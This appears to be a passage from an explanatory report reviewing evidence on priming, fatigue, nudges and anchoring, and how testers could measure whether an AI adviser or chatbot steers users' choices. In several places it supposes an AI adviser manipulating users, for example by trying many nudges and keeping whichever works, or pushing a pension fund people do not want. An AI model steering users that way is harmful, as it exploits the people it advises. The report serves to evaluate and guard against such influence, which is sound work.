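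The evidence gives little reason to expect a few stray adjectives to change what a user orders. Five minutes of writing about professors is a much stronger prime, and even the upper end of the confidence interval for its effect was one percentage point on a quiz. Semantic priming would make the user slightly quicker to recognise the word "champagne", but that is no reason to think the user would order any.

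So testers shouldn't measure a chatbot's influence by counting loaded words in its replies. If they suspect the words matter, they can keep the advice and options fixed, add the words for a random half of users, and compare the bookings. A system prompt that told the chatbot to plant the words would still be evidence of the developer's intent.

Wording can still do harm without priming. For example, "Only two rooms left" can change a user's decision because the user reads it and believes it.

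### Claims that an AI wears people down

Ego depletion is a poor basis for this claim in short conversations. Even tasks designed to deplete self-control had effect sizes of about 0.1 or less, and most chats take much less effort than one of those tasks, writing a story without the letters "a" and "n".

Long sessions are more of a worry. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot until three in the morning is tired, and Dang and colleagues give some reason to think that tired people are worse at restraining themselves. But their study measured errors on a key-pressing task and did not test persuasion. Fatigue might make people easier to persuade because they scrutinise arguments less, or harder to persuade because they stop reading.

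There is little direct evidence about AI. The 2025 and 2026 trials by Sabour, Akbulut, Herdağdelen and their colleagues measured how much advisers influenced people, but the researchers did not set out to isolate the effects of hidden cues or user fatigue. Their results therefore neither support nor rule out the claim that an adviser succeeded through subliminal wording or by exhausting people.

A tester could study fatigue by randomly assigning users to 5 or 40 minutes of dull, demanding work with one chatbot, then having a second chatbot make the same pitch to everyone. If fatigue affected persuasion as much as it affected the key-pressing task, about 150 people per group would be enough. If the effect were 0.06, as in 2021, each group would need more than 4,000. Using a second chatbot helps separate fatigue from pressure, because a user who gives in to the first chatbot's eleventh request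 may just want the requests to stop. That pressure should mostly disappear when a different chatbot makes the pitch.

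## What a near-zero average for nudges means

The best-known evidence against nudges is an average effect over hundreds of different studies, which fell from 0.43 to about zero once researchers corrected it for unpublished results. Laboratories can't test nudging as a whole by repeating one or two experiments many times, as they could with ego depletion, because nudges range from reordered menus to text messages at bedtime. How far the average bears on any single nudge depends on what went into it and what the correction assumes.

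### The average before correction

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) first reported an average effect size of 0.45. According to *How effective is nudging?*, a blog post about the correction on erikgahner.dk, the researchers later revised about 50 of the effect sizes, dropping a few that came from a retracted study. The corrected dataset has 447 effects from 212 publications, with an average of 0.43.

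The meta-analysis sorted the nudges into three types. Information nudges make facts easier to see or understand, for example by telling households how much energy their neighbours use. Structure nudges change how the options are arranged, for example by setting a default. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already meant to do. Structure nudges had the largest effects in every area of behaviour. Rewording an option counts as an information nudge, so framing and defaults fall into different types.

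Mertens and colleagues noticed that small studies reported larger effects, and they estimated the average effect under moderate (0.31) and severe (0.08) publication bias. They thought the data only partly supported the severe case and kept 0.43 as their headline estimate. Most of the later dispute is about whether keeping it was reasonable.

### How the corrections work

A selection model tries to reconstruct the results that would exist if researchers had published everything.

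1. The analyst assumes a shape for the true effects, usually a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ.
2. Sampling error widens it. If a study has standard error *s*, its result should vary around μ with variance τ² + *s*².
3. Each kind of result gets a relative chance of publication, for example 1 if it is significant and ω if it isn't.
4. A computer searches for the values of μ, τ and ω that make the published results most likely.

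Suppose journals have published 60 significant results and 20 nonsignificant ones, and the best-fitting ω is 0.1. The 20 then represent 200 nonsignificant results that researchers obtained, so the share of significant results drops from 75% to 23%, and the estimate of μ drops too.

The main evidence about ω is a jump in the number of results at the significance threshold. Without a filter, about as many results should fall just below the threshold as just above it. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, looked at the strongest result in each of 26 academic papers on nudges. That result was less than one standard error above the threshold in nine papers, and less than one standard error below it in only two.

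Another method uses the size of the studies. The analyst fits a line,

reported effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *s*,

and takes *b*₀, the prediction for a study so large that *s* is zero, as the corrected average. In the nudge data the slope *b*₁ was 2.10. A study with 50 people per group has a standard error of about 0.2, so it would typically report an effect 0.42 higher than an enormous study would. The weakness of this method is that it treats the whole difference between small and large studies as bias. Some of it may be real, if researchers with 50 participants talk to them in person and researchers with 50,000 send a letter.

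Maier and colleagues used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which combines both methods. It fits many models that differ in whether the average effect is exactly zero, whether the true effect varies between studies, and what kind of publication bias is present. The corrected average is the mean of all the models' estimates, with more weight given to models that predicted the data better.

The method also gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the average is zero than if it isn't. For all nudges together it was 0.95, so the data hardly favoured either possibility. If models that assume a zero average and models that assume a nonzero one start with equal weight, they end up with 49% and 51%. The corrected figure of 0.04 is therefore an average of zero and an estimate of about 0.08, weighted roughly equally.

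### What was left after correction

| Nudges | Uncorrected average (d) | Corrected, all results | Corrected, one result per study | Bayes factor for a zero average (all results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Health | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 9 |
| Food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 5 |
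| Environment | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4 |
| Finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41 |
| Prosocial behaviour | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Other | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.4 |

Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that the average effect is zero for information nudges and financial nudges. The evidence is inconclusive for structure nudges, whose 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) runs from 0 to 0.43 and so includes the original headline figure.

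The results also depend on how the analyst handles studies that report several effects. Keeping only the most precise effect from each study raises the overall average from 0.04 to 0.11, and the data then favour a nonzero average by about three to one.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data, and all gave averages far below 0.43. A selection model gave −0.01, averaging only the studies with enough statistical power gave 0.07, and adding mirror images of existing studies to stand in for small ones that seemed to be missing gave 0.08. They also pointed out that the effects vary widely. Under severe publication bias, 95% of them would lie within 1.00 of the average, although uneven publication bias may account for much of that spread. They expected small and inconsistent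 effects from most nudges, and named defaults as an exception.

### Whether the average means anything

Simmons and colleagues, who consider such averages meaningless, looked up the largest and smallest effects for reminders and for food. The largest food effect, 3.08, came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta on days when it served bigger portions. The researcher who ran that study told them it involved no nudge. The smallest, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Its designers had expected fewer people to choose those dishes, so the effect could just as easily have gone into the average as +0.24.

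The largest reminder effect, 1.18, came from text messages telling teenagers to go to bed. The messages made a significant difference among the 20 white teenagers but not across all 46, and the meta-analysis included only the white subgroup.

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues reply that an average is useful precisely for results like this one. Few people would advise a government to expect 1.18 from bedtime texts. They would pull the figure towards what similar nudges achieve, and the average and spread of those nudges determine how far:

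estimate = average + *w* × (result − average), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

For assistance nudges, the corrected average is 0.005 and τ is 0.117. The teenagers' result has a standard error of about 0.5, so *w* is about 0.05 and the estimate falls from 1.18 to 0.07.

That is a sensible way to treat a tiny study, but the answer depends heavily on which nudges count as similar. With the average and spread for all nudges (0.04 and 0.321), the same formula gives about 0.37. The statistics can't settle which comparison group is right. Simmons and colleagues make a related point with three structures that are two storeys, two metres and two Taylor Swifts high. Their average height is 2, with no variation, but that average is meaningless because the units differ.

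This criticism applies less to an average for a single technique. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covers 89 health studies of one technique, telling people what others do or approve of. An adviser uses this technique when it tells a user "most people your age exercise more than this." The small positive average disappeared after a robust Bayesian correction, which gave moderate evidence for no average effect. Results still varied a lot between studies.

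Maier and colleagues also concede that their title went too far and that they would now write "No Overall Evidence". They stress that an inconclusive Bayes factor is not evidence against nudges. Their corrected estimate of how much effects vary implies that 21.5% of academic nudges have effects above 0.3.

### Where the missing negative results went

Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, plotted the published effects in each area. In most areas, the effects stop abruptly at or just below zero but have a long tail to the right. Bakdash and Marusich think this cutoff exists because researchers suppressed unfavourable results.

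Schimmack, in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026), argues that the published results have another explanation. If the effects of nudges follow a normal distribution centred near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire, because the distribution is symmetric. With the average of 0.04 and the spread of 0.32 from Maier and colleagues, the share is about 45%. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models account for this gap with the assumption that a great many negative results went unpublished. Schimmack instead proposes that few nudges backfire, most do very little, and a minority work well. Both accounts would produce roughly the same published results, so he thinks the near-zero average comes from the assumption of symmetry.

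He is right that 45% is hard to believe, since it's not obvious why so many reminders would make people forget. But his own account doesn't easily explain the 91% either. A nudge that does nothing will give a negative estimate about half the time by chance. If nobody had suppressed negative results, at most 18% of nudges could be useless, because only 9% of estimates are negative. So either some negative results are missing, or the weak nudges mostly have small positive effects that large studies measured accurately.

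Schimmack also averages only the true effects that are positive, and gets 0.26 under the robust Bayesian model and 0.44 under the selection model. He concludes that the corrections never shrank the positive effects to nothing. But this average would be sizeable even if nudges backfired as often as they worked, provided the effects varied enough, because the positive half of any normal distribution centred on zero averages 0.8 times the standard deviation. A tester who picks a nudge also doesn't know in advance whether its true effect is positive, so they can't count on an effect of this size.

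Schimmack's other estimate is more useful to a tester. His z-curve method uses only positive results and doesn't assume a normal distribution. With it, he estimates that their average true effect is 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. The interval is wide because the number of missing weak positive results is uncertain. Of the published positive results, 66% were significant. Among all the positive results that researchers obtained, an estimated 46% were significant, but the share could be anywhere from 17% to 73%. The 46% estimate implies that about 43 nonsignificant positive results are missing for every 100 positive results published, and the range implies anywhere from about 290 to none.

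Schimmack estimates that 6% of the significant positive findings are false (interval 2% to 25%), and that 72% would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. These figures are fairly good evidence that many published nudges had some effect, but much weaker evidence of how large those effects were.

### Trials that nobody filtered

Researchers can study some government nudge trials whether or not a journal published the results. DellaVigna and Linos obtained every trial run between 2015 and July 2019 by two American "nudge units", the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. They kept the randomised trials with a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether somebody got vaccinated or paid a fine. They excluded defaults, which the units had tested in only one trial.

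| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 243 |
| People | 505,337 | 23.5 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect, in percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |

The average effect in the nudge units was 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, so it is small but clearly above zero. Dividing it by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 17.2% base rate, √(0.172 × 0.828) = 0.38, gives a d of about 0.04, which can be compared with the corrected averages. Averaging the proportional changes in the odds instead gives about 0.15, because the nudges had larger proportional effects on behaviours that were rare to begin with.

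These trials also help with the argument about symmetry. DellaVigna and Linos found that a single normal distribution fitted the nudge-unit results badly and a mixture of two fitted much better. In the mixture, 78% of trials came from a group with an average effect of 0.34 points, and the rest came from a group with an average of 5.1 points. This is close to Schimmack's proposal that many nudges barely work and a minority work quite well, and it comes from data without a publication filter. The overall average is still small, however.

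Applying the mixture to the academic trials and correcting for publication bias lowered the average from 8.7 to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. Even without the assumption of symmetry, then, the corrected average was well below the published figure, though still somewhat above zero.

Publication bias also inflates average effects less when trials are large. Sixteen of the nudge-unit trials became academic papers, and significant results were over-represented among them too. Their average effect was still only about 1 point, because estimates from such large samples tend to be close to the true effect.

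In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Simmons and colleagues found serious errors in the academic sample. The three largest effects came from a study in a Swedish supermarket, where somebody dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. The researchers compared those shoppers' purchases with the previous week's sales rather than with a randomly assigned control group. Another large effect came from a researcher whose university had found him guilty of falsifying data. DellaVigna and Linos rechecked the largest half of the effects and lowered the academic average to 6.4 points, which is still more than four times the nudge-unit figure.

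Some of that gap probably reflects real differences between the nudges. The academic trials used more face-to-face contact, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. In the published version of their paper (2022), DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. An AI adviser that answers questions and remembers what a user said may be more like face-to-face contact than a letter, so 1.4 points could underestimate its effect. Nobody has established that, and the face-to-face trials were also generally smaller.

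People who know the published literature tend to overestimate the effect of nudges. DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people, mostly academics and students, to predict the nudge-unit average. The median guess was 4 percentage points, while staff who worked in nudge units guessed 1.95.

### The same dispute over environmental behaviour

*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 effects from 91 field studies. The interventions were meant to get people to save energy, recycle or drive less without paying them. The average effect was 0.09 in the intended direction before correction. After a robust Bayesian correction, it was 0.000, and the data were about 64 times as likely under a zero average as under a nonzero one.

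That result is less conclusive than it seems, because nearly all of the weight went to one model, which fits a straight line relating effects to standard errors. Studies with fewer than 100 people per group had an uncorrected average of 0.34, and studies with more than 500 had an average of 0.03, so the line falls steeply as studies get larger. When Hardaker and colleagues removed models of this kind and kept only selection models, the average was 0.06 and the Bayes factor dropped from 64 to 0.78, which is inconclusive.

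The answer therefore depends on why small studies found larger effects. The average effect was 0.28 in studies of volunteers and 0.04 in studies of people who hadn't volunteered. If the small studies relied more on volunteers, some of their larger effects may be genuine, at least for volunteers.

Only 11 of the 144 effects came from what the dataset calls nudges. Their corrected average was 0.17, the highest of any type of intervention, with an interval from 0 to 0.45 and an inconclusive Bayes factor. The paper is weak evidence that green nudges fail, because most of its evidence is about leaflets, appeals and comparisons with neighbours.

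Larger collections of studies have not resolved the disagreement. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges, covering 1,638 studies. The average effect in that synthesis was 0.29 after one correction for publication bias and 0.004 after a correction for small-study effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses, including some of financial incentives, and found a corrected average of 0.06, with strong evidence that it is above zero. The average for nudges other than defaults seems most likely to be between 0 and 0.15, but more studies of the same quality probably won't narrow that range much.

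### What a tester can assume about one nudge

A tester who knows only that an intervention is a nudge should expect a small effect, and should not plan a test around 0.43. The average matters less as direct evidence about the nudge accumulates. Suppose two studies of different nudges each report an effect of 0.40, one with 25 people per group and the other with 2,000. Using the shrinkage formula with the average and spread for all nudges, the estimate from the small study falls to about 0.24, while the estimate from the large one stays at 0.40. Even 0.24 is probably too high, because the formula doesn't account for the chance that the small study was published because its result was high. If a nudge has been tested in a large preregistered trial, the average for other nudges barely matters. Defaults therefore need separate treatment, since they have their own meta-analysis.

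The corrected average describes a nudge picked at random, so it doesn't show that a particular nudge has no effect, or that an AI adviser is harmless because it relies on nudges. An adviser, or the company that runs it, can try several nudges and keep whichever works. If ten nudges came from different trials like those in the nudge units, the chance that at least one belonged to the more effective group, which averages about 5 points, would be 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%. Somebody would still have to find out which one it was, but a chatbot with millions of users could test all ten in an afternoon.

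Researchers know little about how to predict which nudges will be effective. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) uses 123 randomised trials to look for systematic differences, including in how motivated people already were. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people are more susceptible when the nudge favours something they already wanted, and that telling them about the nudge makes no difference. If so, a nudge that raises pension contributions among employees who meant to save more may do little to sell them a fund they don't want. A tester worried about harmful steering would have to check whether the nudge makes people more likely to buy the unwanted fund.

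## Anchoring: the effect of a first number

Anchoring has a much better record than social priming or the average nudge. In the standard experiment, people who consider a number before estimating something give estimates closer to that number. A very large replication found the same effect. But the term also covers experiments in which the number came from dice or the name of a phone, and those findings have mostly held up poorly in later tests. An AI adviser could supply any of these kinds of number.

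### The two-question procedure

Jacowitz and Kahneman developed a way to measure the effect in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They asked a calibration group to estimate 15 uncertain quantities without being shown a number first. The other participants judged whether each quantity was higher or lower than a given number, then estimated it. The calibration group contained 53 of the study's 156 Berkeley students, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments to check whether AI agents can stand in for human participants.

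Jacowitz and Kahneman set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's estimates. About 15% of that group had guessed below the low anchor, so it was extreme but still a number students might believe. Using percentiles also made the questions comparable, so they could pool results from questions about rivers and populations.

One question was about the length of the Mississippi. The calibration group's median estimate was 800 miles. The median was 300 among students who first considered whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who considered 2,000 miles. The anchoring index divides the difference between the two medians by the difference between the two anchors:

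(1,500 − 300) / (2,000 − 70) = 1,200 / 1,930 ≈ 0.62.

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the medians were as far apart as the anchors. We can also measure each anchor's effect separately by comparing it with the calibration group's median of 800 miles. The low anchor of 70 miles lowered the median to 300, which is 68% of the distance to the anchor. The high anchor of 2,000 miles raised it to 1,500, which is 58% of the distance.

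The anchoring index gives the shift in people's answers as a share of the gap between the anchors, whereas d compares that shift with how widely the answers spread. If individual guesses about a river's length range from 50 miles to 20,000, d can be small even when the index is 0.62.

### Four questions in 36 samples

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. They used four of the 1995 anchoring questions with one change, which was to give participants the anchor as information instead of asking whether the quantity was higher or lower. For example, they told participants that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco, or that it is less than 6,000 miles away.

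In the table, I² is the share of the variation between samples that sampling error does not explain. The index uses average estimates instead of medians.

| Quantity | Limits given | Average estimates | Index | d | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | over 100, under 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 | 40% |
| Height of Everest (feet) | over 2,000, under 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 | 75% |
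| Population of Chicago | over 200,000, under 5 million | 1.03 million and 3 million | 0.41 | 1.79 | 91% |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | over 1,500, under 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 64% |

All four questions gave a significant effect in the expected direction in all 36 samples, which was true of none of the other effects. The size of the effect varied between samples, and Klein and colleagues suggest this was because some samples knew more about Everest or Chicago than others. It made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or in the US or abroad. The researchers had to revise their planned analysis because the anchoring answers had such erratic distributions, but effects this large are unlikely to depend on the change.

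The anchors moved people less in the replication than in 1995, yet the effect size d was larger than the 1995 average of 0.93 across the 15 questions. For the Chicago question, the 1995 medians were 600,000 and 5.05 million, which gives an anchoring index of 0.93, compared with 0.41 in the replication. The index for the Everest question fell from 0.79 to 0.52.

Part of the explanation is that Klein and colleagues had to derive the original d from an average correlation in a study with a different design. The new wording may also have raised d. Somebody who has just been told that New York is less than 6,000 miles away won't answer 9,000, so the limit should narrow the spread of the answers. Since d is the difference between the averages divided by that spread, it can rise even when the averages move closer together. A tester therefore shouldn't expect a d of 2 from an adviser that mentions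 a number without saying whether the true answer is higher or lower.

The wider literature gives a lower but still large figure. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effects and found an average of 0.825 (confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). They found extensive publication bias, but the average stayed large after they corrected for it. An earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, described the reduction as small. The average for nudges, by contrast, almost disappeared after correction. However, I² for the anchoring effects was 94%, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular procedure.

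### Numbers that people know are random

The variation matters because the procedures differ in how much reason people have to think the number is relevant.

| Source of the number | Early result (d) | Later result (d) | People in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on the quantity itself | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 5,284 to 5,627 per question |
| Digits of a person's own ID number, treated as a price | 0.84 | 0.79 | 116 |
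| A price that people rolled on dice | close to 0 | 0.09 | 316 |
| The name of a product | 0.30 | 0.04 | 6,826 |

The best-known experiment with irrelevant numbers is by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. In 2003 they had 55 MBA students treat the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for a bottle of wine and several other products, and then gave the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered two to three times as much as the 20% with the lowest.

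In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) made it obvious to participants that the first number was random. Each of the 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice in front of an experimenter to set a price, so a six and a four meant €6.40. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept, under rules that made honesty the best strategy. People who had rolled high prices asked for €6.07 on average, compared with €5.79 for those who had rolled low ones. For each extra euro on the dice, the asking price rose by about 2 cents, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents.

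With 158 people in each half, the 95% interval for d runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.31. This rules out an effect near the original 0.84, but a small one is still possible.

Ioannidis and colleagues then compared earlier experiments with real payments. When people could see that the number was random, the average effect on prices was close to zero. When the number was informative, or people might have thought it was, the effect was sizeable. They put social security digits in the second group because about a third of the participants in a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson had said they found the digits informative. They think anchoring on prices happens because people mistake an irrelevant number for a relevant one, and they suggest calling it a perception bias instead.

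Chapman and Johnson's own data fit this account poorly. The link between digits and answers was about a quarter as strong among people who called the digits informative as among people who didn't, though people may be bad at reporting what influenced them. The comparison also relies on only two papers with visibly random prices, and those papers may differ from the rest in other ways.

Anchoring may affect estimates of facts differently from prices. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of United Nations member countries were African. The number on the wheel had a marked effect on their answers, so a random number might still influence someone who has no idea of the answer. However, Schley and Weingarten report that random numbers in general have smaller effects, and perhaps none.

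### Suggested amounts

A 2016 study by Minah Jung and others, which Ioannidis and colleagues included in their comparison, is the most relevant to the pension adviser. More than 19,000 people saw a default amount, which they could reasonably take as a recommendation, before deciding how much to pay under a pay-what-you-want scheme. Those who saw high amounts paid about 13% more than those who saw low ones, an effect size of 0.14.

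That is far below the effects for Everest and Chicago, even though the number was clearly relevant. People deciding how much of their own money to spend usually have some idea of what they want, whereas few people have any idea how many babies are born in a day. Choosing a pension contribution is more like deciding how much to spend, although many employees know little about pensions and might be easier to influence than someone making an everyday purchase.

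A test needs far more people to detect a small anchoring effect than a large one. By the formula 15.7 / d², where d is the effect size, it needs about 12 people per group to detect an effect as large as the one for the distance to New York, but about 800 to detect an effect of 0.14. If employees roll dice for the number and respond as the wine sellers did, the test needs nearly 2,000 per group.

### Numbers in the background

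Some researchers have claimed that a number can act as an anchor even if nobody asks people to think about it. In a 2008 experiment by Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich, 207 people predicted what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. Their average prediction was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17.

A later multi-lab replication with 6,826 people found averages of 49.9% and 49.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Critcher and Gilovich had used paper and pencil, in case the number keys on a keyboard interfered, so 11 of the sites did the same. Among the 1,112 people at those sites, the difference was a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

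David Shanks and others reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new studies, as Schimmack notes in *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a 2021 post on his Replication Index blog. Lukas Röseler and others reported in 2021 that two close, preregistered replications of subliminal anchoring, which uses numbers people cannot consciously see, had failed. These results fit the idea that a number people only glimpse should affect their judgments less than one they have to consider, but they can't count as a test of that idea because they came before it.

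So an adviser that mentions its "40,000 happy members" shortly before an employee picks a contribution percentage probably won't raise that percentage through anchoring. The phrase may still influence the employee by making the scheme sound popular.

### Why people move towards the number

Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring, even in the procedures that replicate well. The oldest explanation, insufficient adjustment, is that people start from the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a value that seems plausible. Since a range of values seems plausible, they stop at the edge nearest the anchor. If this is right, anything that cuts the adjustment short should leave their estimates closer to the anchor.

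Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), turned the idea into a formal model and tested it by varying how much time people had. Across four studies with 898 people, less time did not bring estimates closer to the anchors. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the model, though they still think some other adjustment model is the most promising way forward. However, in two of the studies, people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options so that they could respond faster, and the anchoring effect vanished, so those studies provide little evidence about whether time pressure strengthens anchoring.

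Evidence about how mental effort affects anchoring is also mixed. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued in 2006 that people adjust further from the first number when they think harder. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two replications of that work, one failed and one mixed. The mixed one found robust anchoring, but neither a distracting second task nor a warning changed it.

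By contrast, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that mental load did increase anchoring. More extreme anchors also increased it, while people who felt they knew more about a topic moved their estimates less toward the anchor. Incentives made little or no difference, which is surprising if people stop adjusting because they don't want to make the effort. This result also conflicts with the meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, in which studies with incentives tended to find smaller effects. The metastudy is probably the better guide here, because studies that pay for accuracy may also differ in other ways from studies that don't.

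A rival explanation is selective retrieval. Considering whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles brings to mind facts that suit a long river, such as the number of states it passes, and people then base their estimates on those facts. Recent evidence weighs against this account. Adam Harris and others reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate one of its key results, and Štěpán Bahník reported in 2021 that anchors do not activate examples associated with their values. The results of the metastudy also fit selective retrieval less well than they fit adjustment, or the idea that anchors have more effect when a person's own judgment is noisy.

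Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed that an anchor distorts the response scale without changing people's impression of the river's length. After someone has thought about 70 miles, 1,000 miles seems very long, so they choose a smaller number to describe the same river. As this account predicts, anchors measured on a different dimension from the answer tend to have weaker effects. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) draws on seven studies to propose a variation, in which an anchor makes answers far from it feel extreme, and people avoid them for that reason.

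Researchers haven't settled which explanation of anchoring is right, and each suggests a different way to protect users. If an adviser's 15% influences an employee by distorting the scale, it should have much less effect when the employee answers in pounds per month. If the employee starts at 15% and stops adjusting too soon, answering in pounds wouldn't help much, but removing distractions might. And if selective retrieval were the cause after all, the adviser could counter it by also giving reasons to save less.

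### Why testers can't pick out people who are prone to anchoring

Anchoring is not a good way to find out which users are easy to influence, even though the effect appeared in all 36 samples. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) combines 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered more than one anchoring question. If some people are generally prone to anchoring, those whose answers shift a lot toward the anchor on one question should also shift a lot on the next. The average correlation between questions was only 0.126, and 33 of the 146 correlations were above 0.3, the level researchers consider desirable for reliable measurement.

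Asking more questions helps, because the noise partly cancels out. The usual formula for the reliability of a score based on *k* questions, when the average correlation between them is *r*, is

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With six questions, the median in these studies, the reliability is about 0.46. A tester would need 28 questions to reach 0.8, a common target for research, and few people would answer that many before using a chatbot.

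Even the high correlations between questions are suspect, because the scores in those studies often tracked how large people's estimates were and so may have measured a habit of writing big numbers. The highest correlation, 0.93, came from an experiment in which people priced three hotels after seeing one anchor.

The large average effect and the poor individual scores are compatible. If an anchor moves nearly everyone by a similar amount, the group average shifts a lot, but most of the differences between people come from what they know about rivers or mountains. Röseler and colleagues add that if stable individual differences don't exist, that would favour explanations such as scale distortion over ones in which the effect depends on how strongly a person adjusts or responds to priming.

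Individual anchoring scores are unreliable, so testers can't use them to tell whether a chatbot targets its most suggestible users. Testers can still compare randomly assigned groups, because that comparison doesn't depend on reliable individual scores.

### When an AI supplies the number

Experiments in which the number comes from an AI still seem to be rare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and later with an AI's recommendation in view. The researchers used a statistical model to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's.

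The experts gave their own first estimates only slightly more weight than the AI's. For example, an expert who first said 40% and then saw an AI recommend 60% would finish at 50% if they weighted the two equally. The AI's number influenced the experts more when they were under time pressure.

*Stuck on Suggestions* calls this an anchoring effect, but its design differs from the standard procedure. The experts had already given an estimate, so both their own number and the AI's could act as anchors. Röseler and colleagues excluded studies with this design from their analysis for that reason. People are also fairly consistent from one question to the next in how far they move from a first estimate towards advice, but not in their scores on anchoring questions. Movement towards advice therefore probably reflects something else as well, such as how much they trust the adviser. The measure of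 reliance in *Stuck on Suggestions* covers both anchoring and automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice.

A simpler explanation for the final estimates approaching the AI's could be that experts correct their own mistakes when they look at a slide again. If the AI is accurate, these corrections will move their estimates towards its number even if they ignore it. To rule this out, researchers would need to change the AI's number without changing the slide.

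The effect of time pressure is also hard to interpret. It seems to contradict the four studies in which less time made no difference, but those studies used numbers that people had little reason to trust. A pathologist who has only a few seconds for a slide knows their judgment will be worse than usual, so relying more on the AI may be sensible. This would produce the same result as a stronger bias.

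### When moving towards the number is sensible

In a classic anchoring experiment, the number is supposed to be arbitrary, so any movement towards it counts as bias. Even there, that is debatable, because the number can be informative. People rarely ask whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles unless it is fairly long. The Mississippi is about 2,300 miles long, and the students who considered 2,000 miles gave estimates closer to the truth than the students who saw no number. The students who considered 70 miles did worse because the researchers had deliberately picked a misleading number.

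A number from an adviser is usually meant to be informative. Suppose an employee wants to know how much money she will need in retirement. Her own estimate has a typical error σ, and the adviser's has a typical error υ. The two errors are independent, and neither estimate is systematically too high or too low. If she moves a share *w* of the way from her own estimate to the adviser's, her expected squared error is

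(1 − *w*)² × σ² + *w*² × υ².

This is smaller than σ², her expected squared error without the advice, as long as *w* is less than 2σ² / (σ² + υ²). So even if the adviser's errors are twice as large as hers, moving less than 40% of the way toward the advice improves her estimate on average. Moving 20% of the way is best in that case, and reduces her expected squared error by a fifth.

This reasoning also explains several experimental results. People who know less about a topic have a larger σ and should move further, as they did in the metastudy. A number from dice contains no information, so people should ignore it, and the wine sellers more or less did. The main result it doesn't explain is the one from the wheel of fortune experiment.

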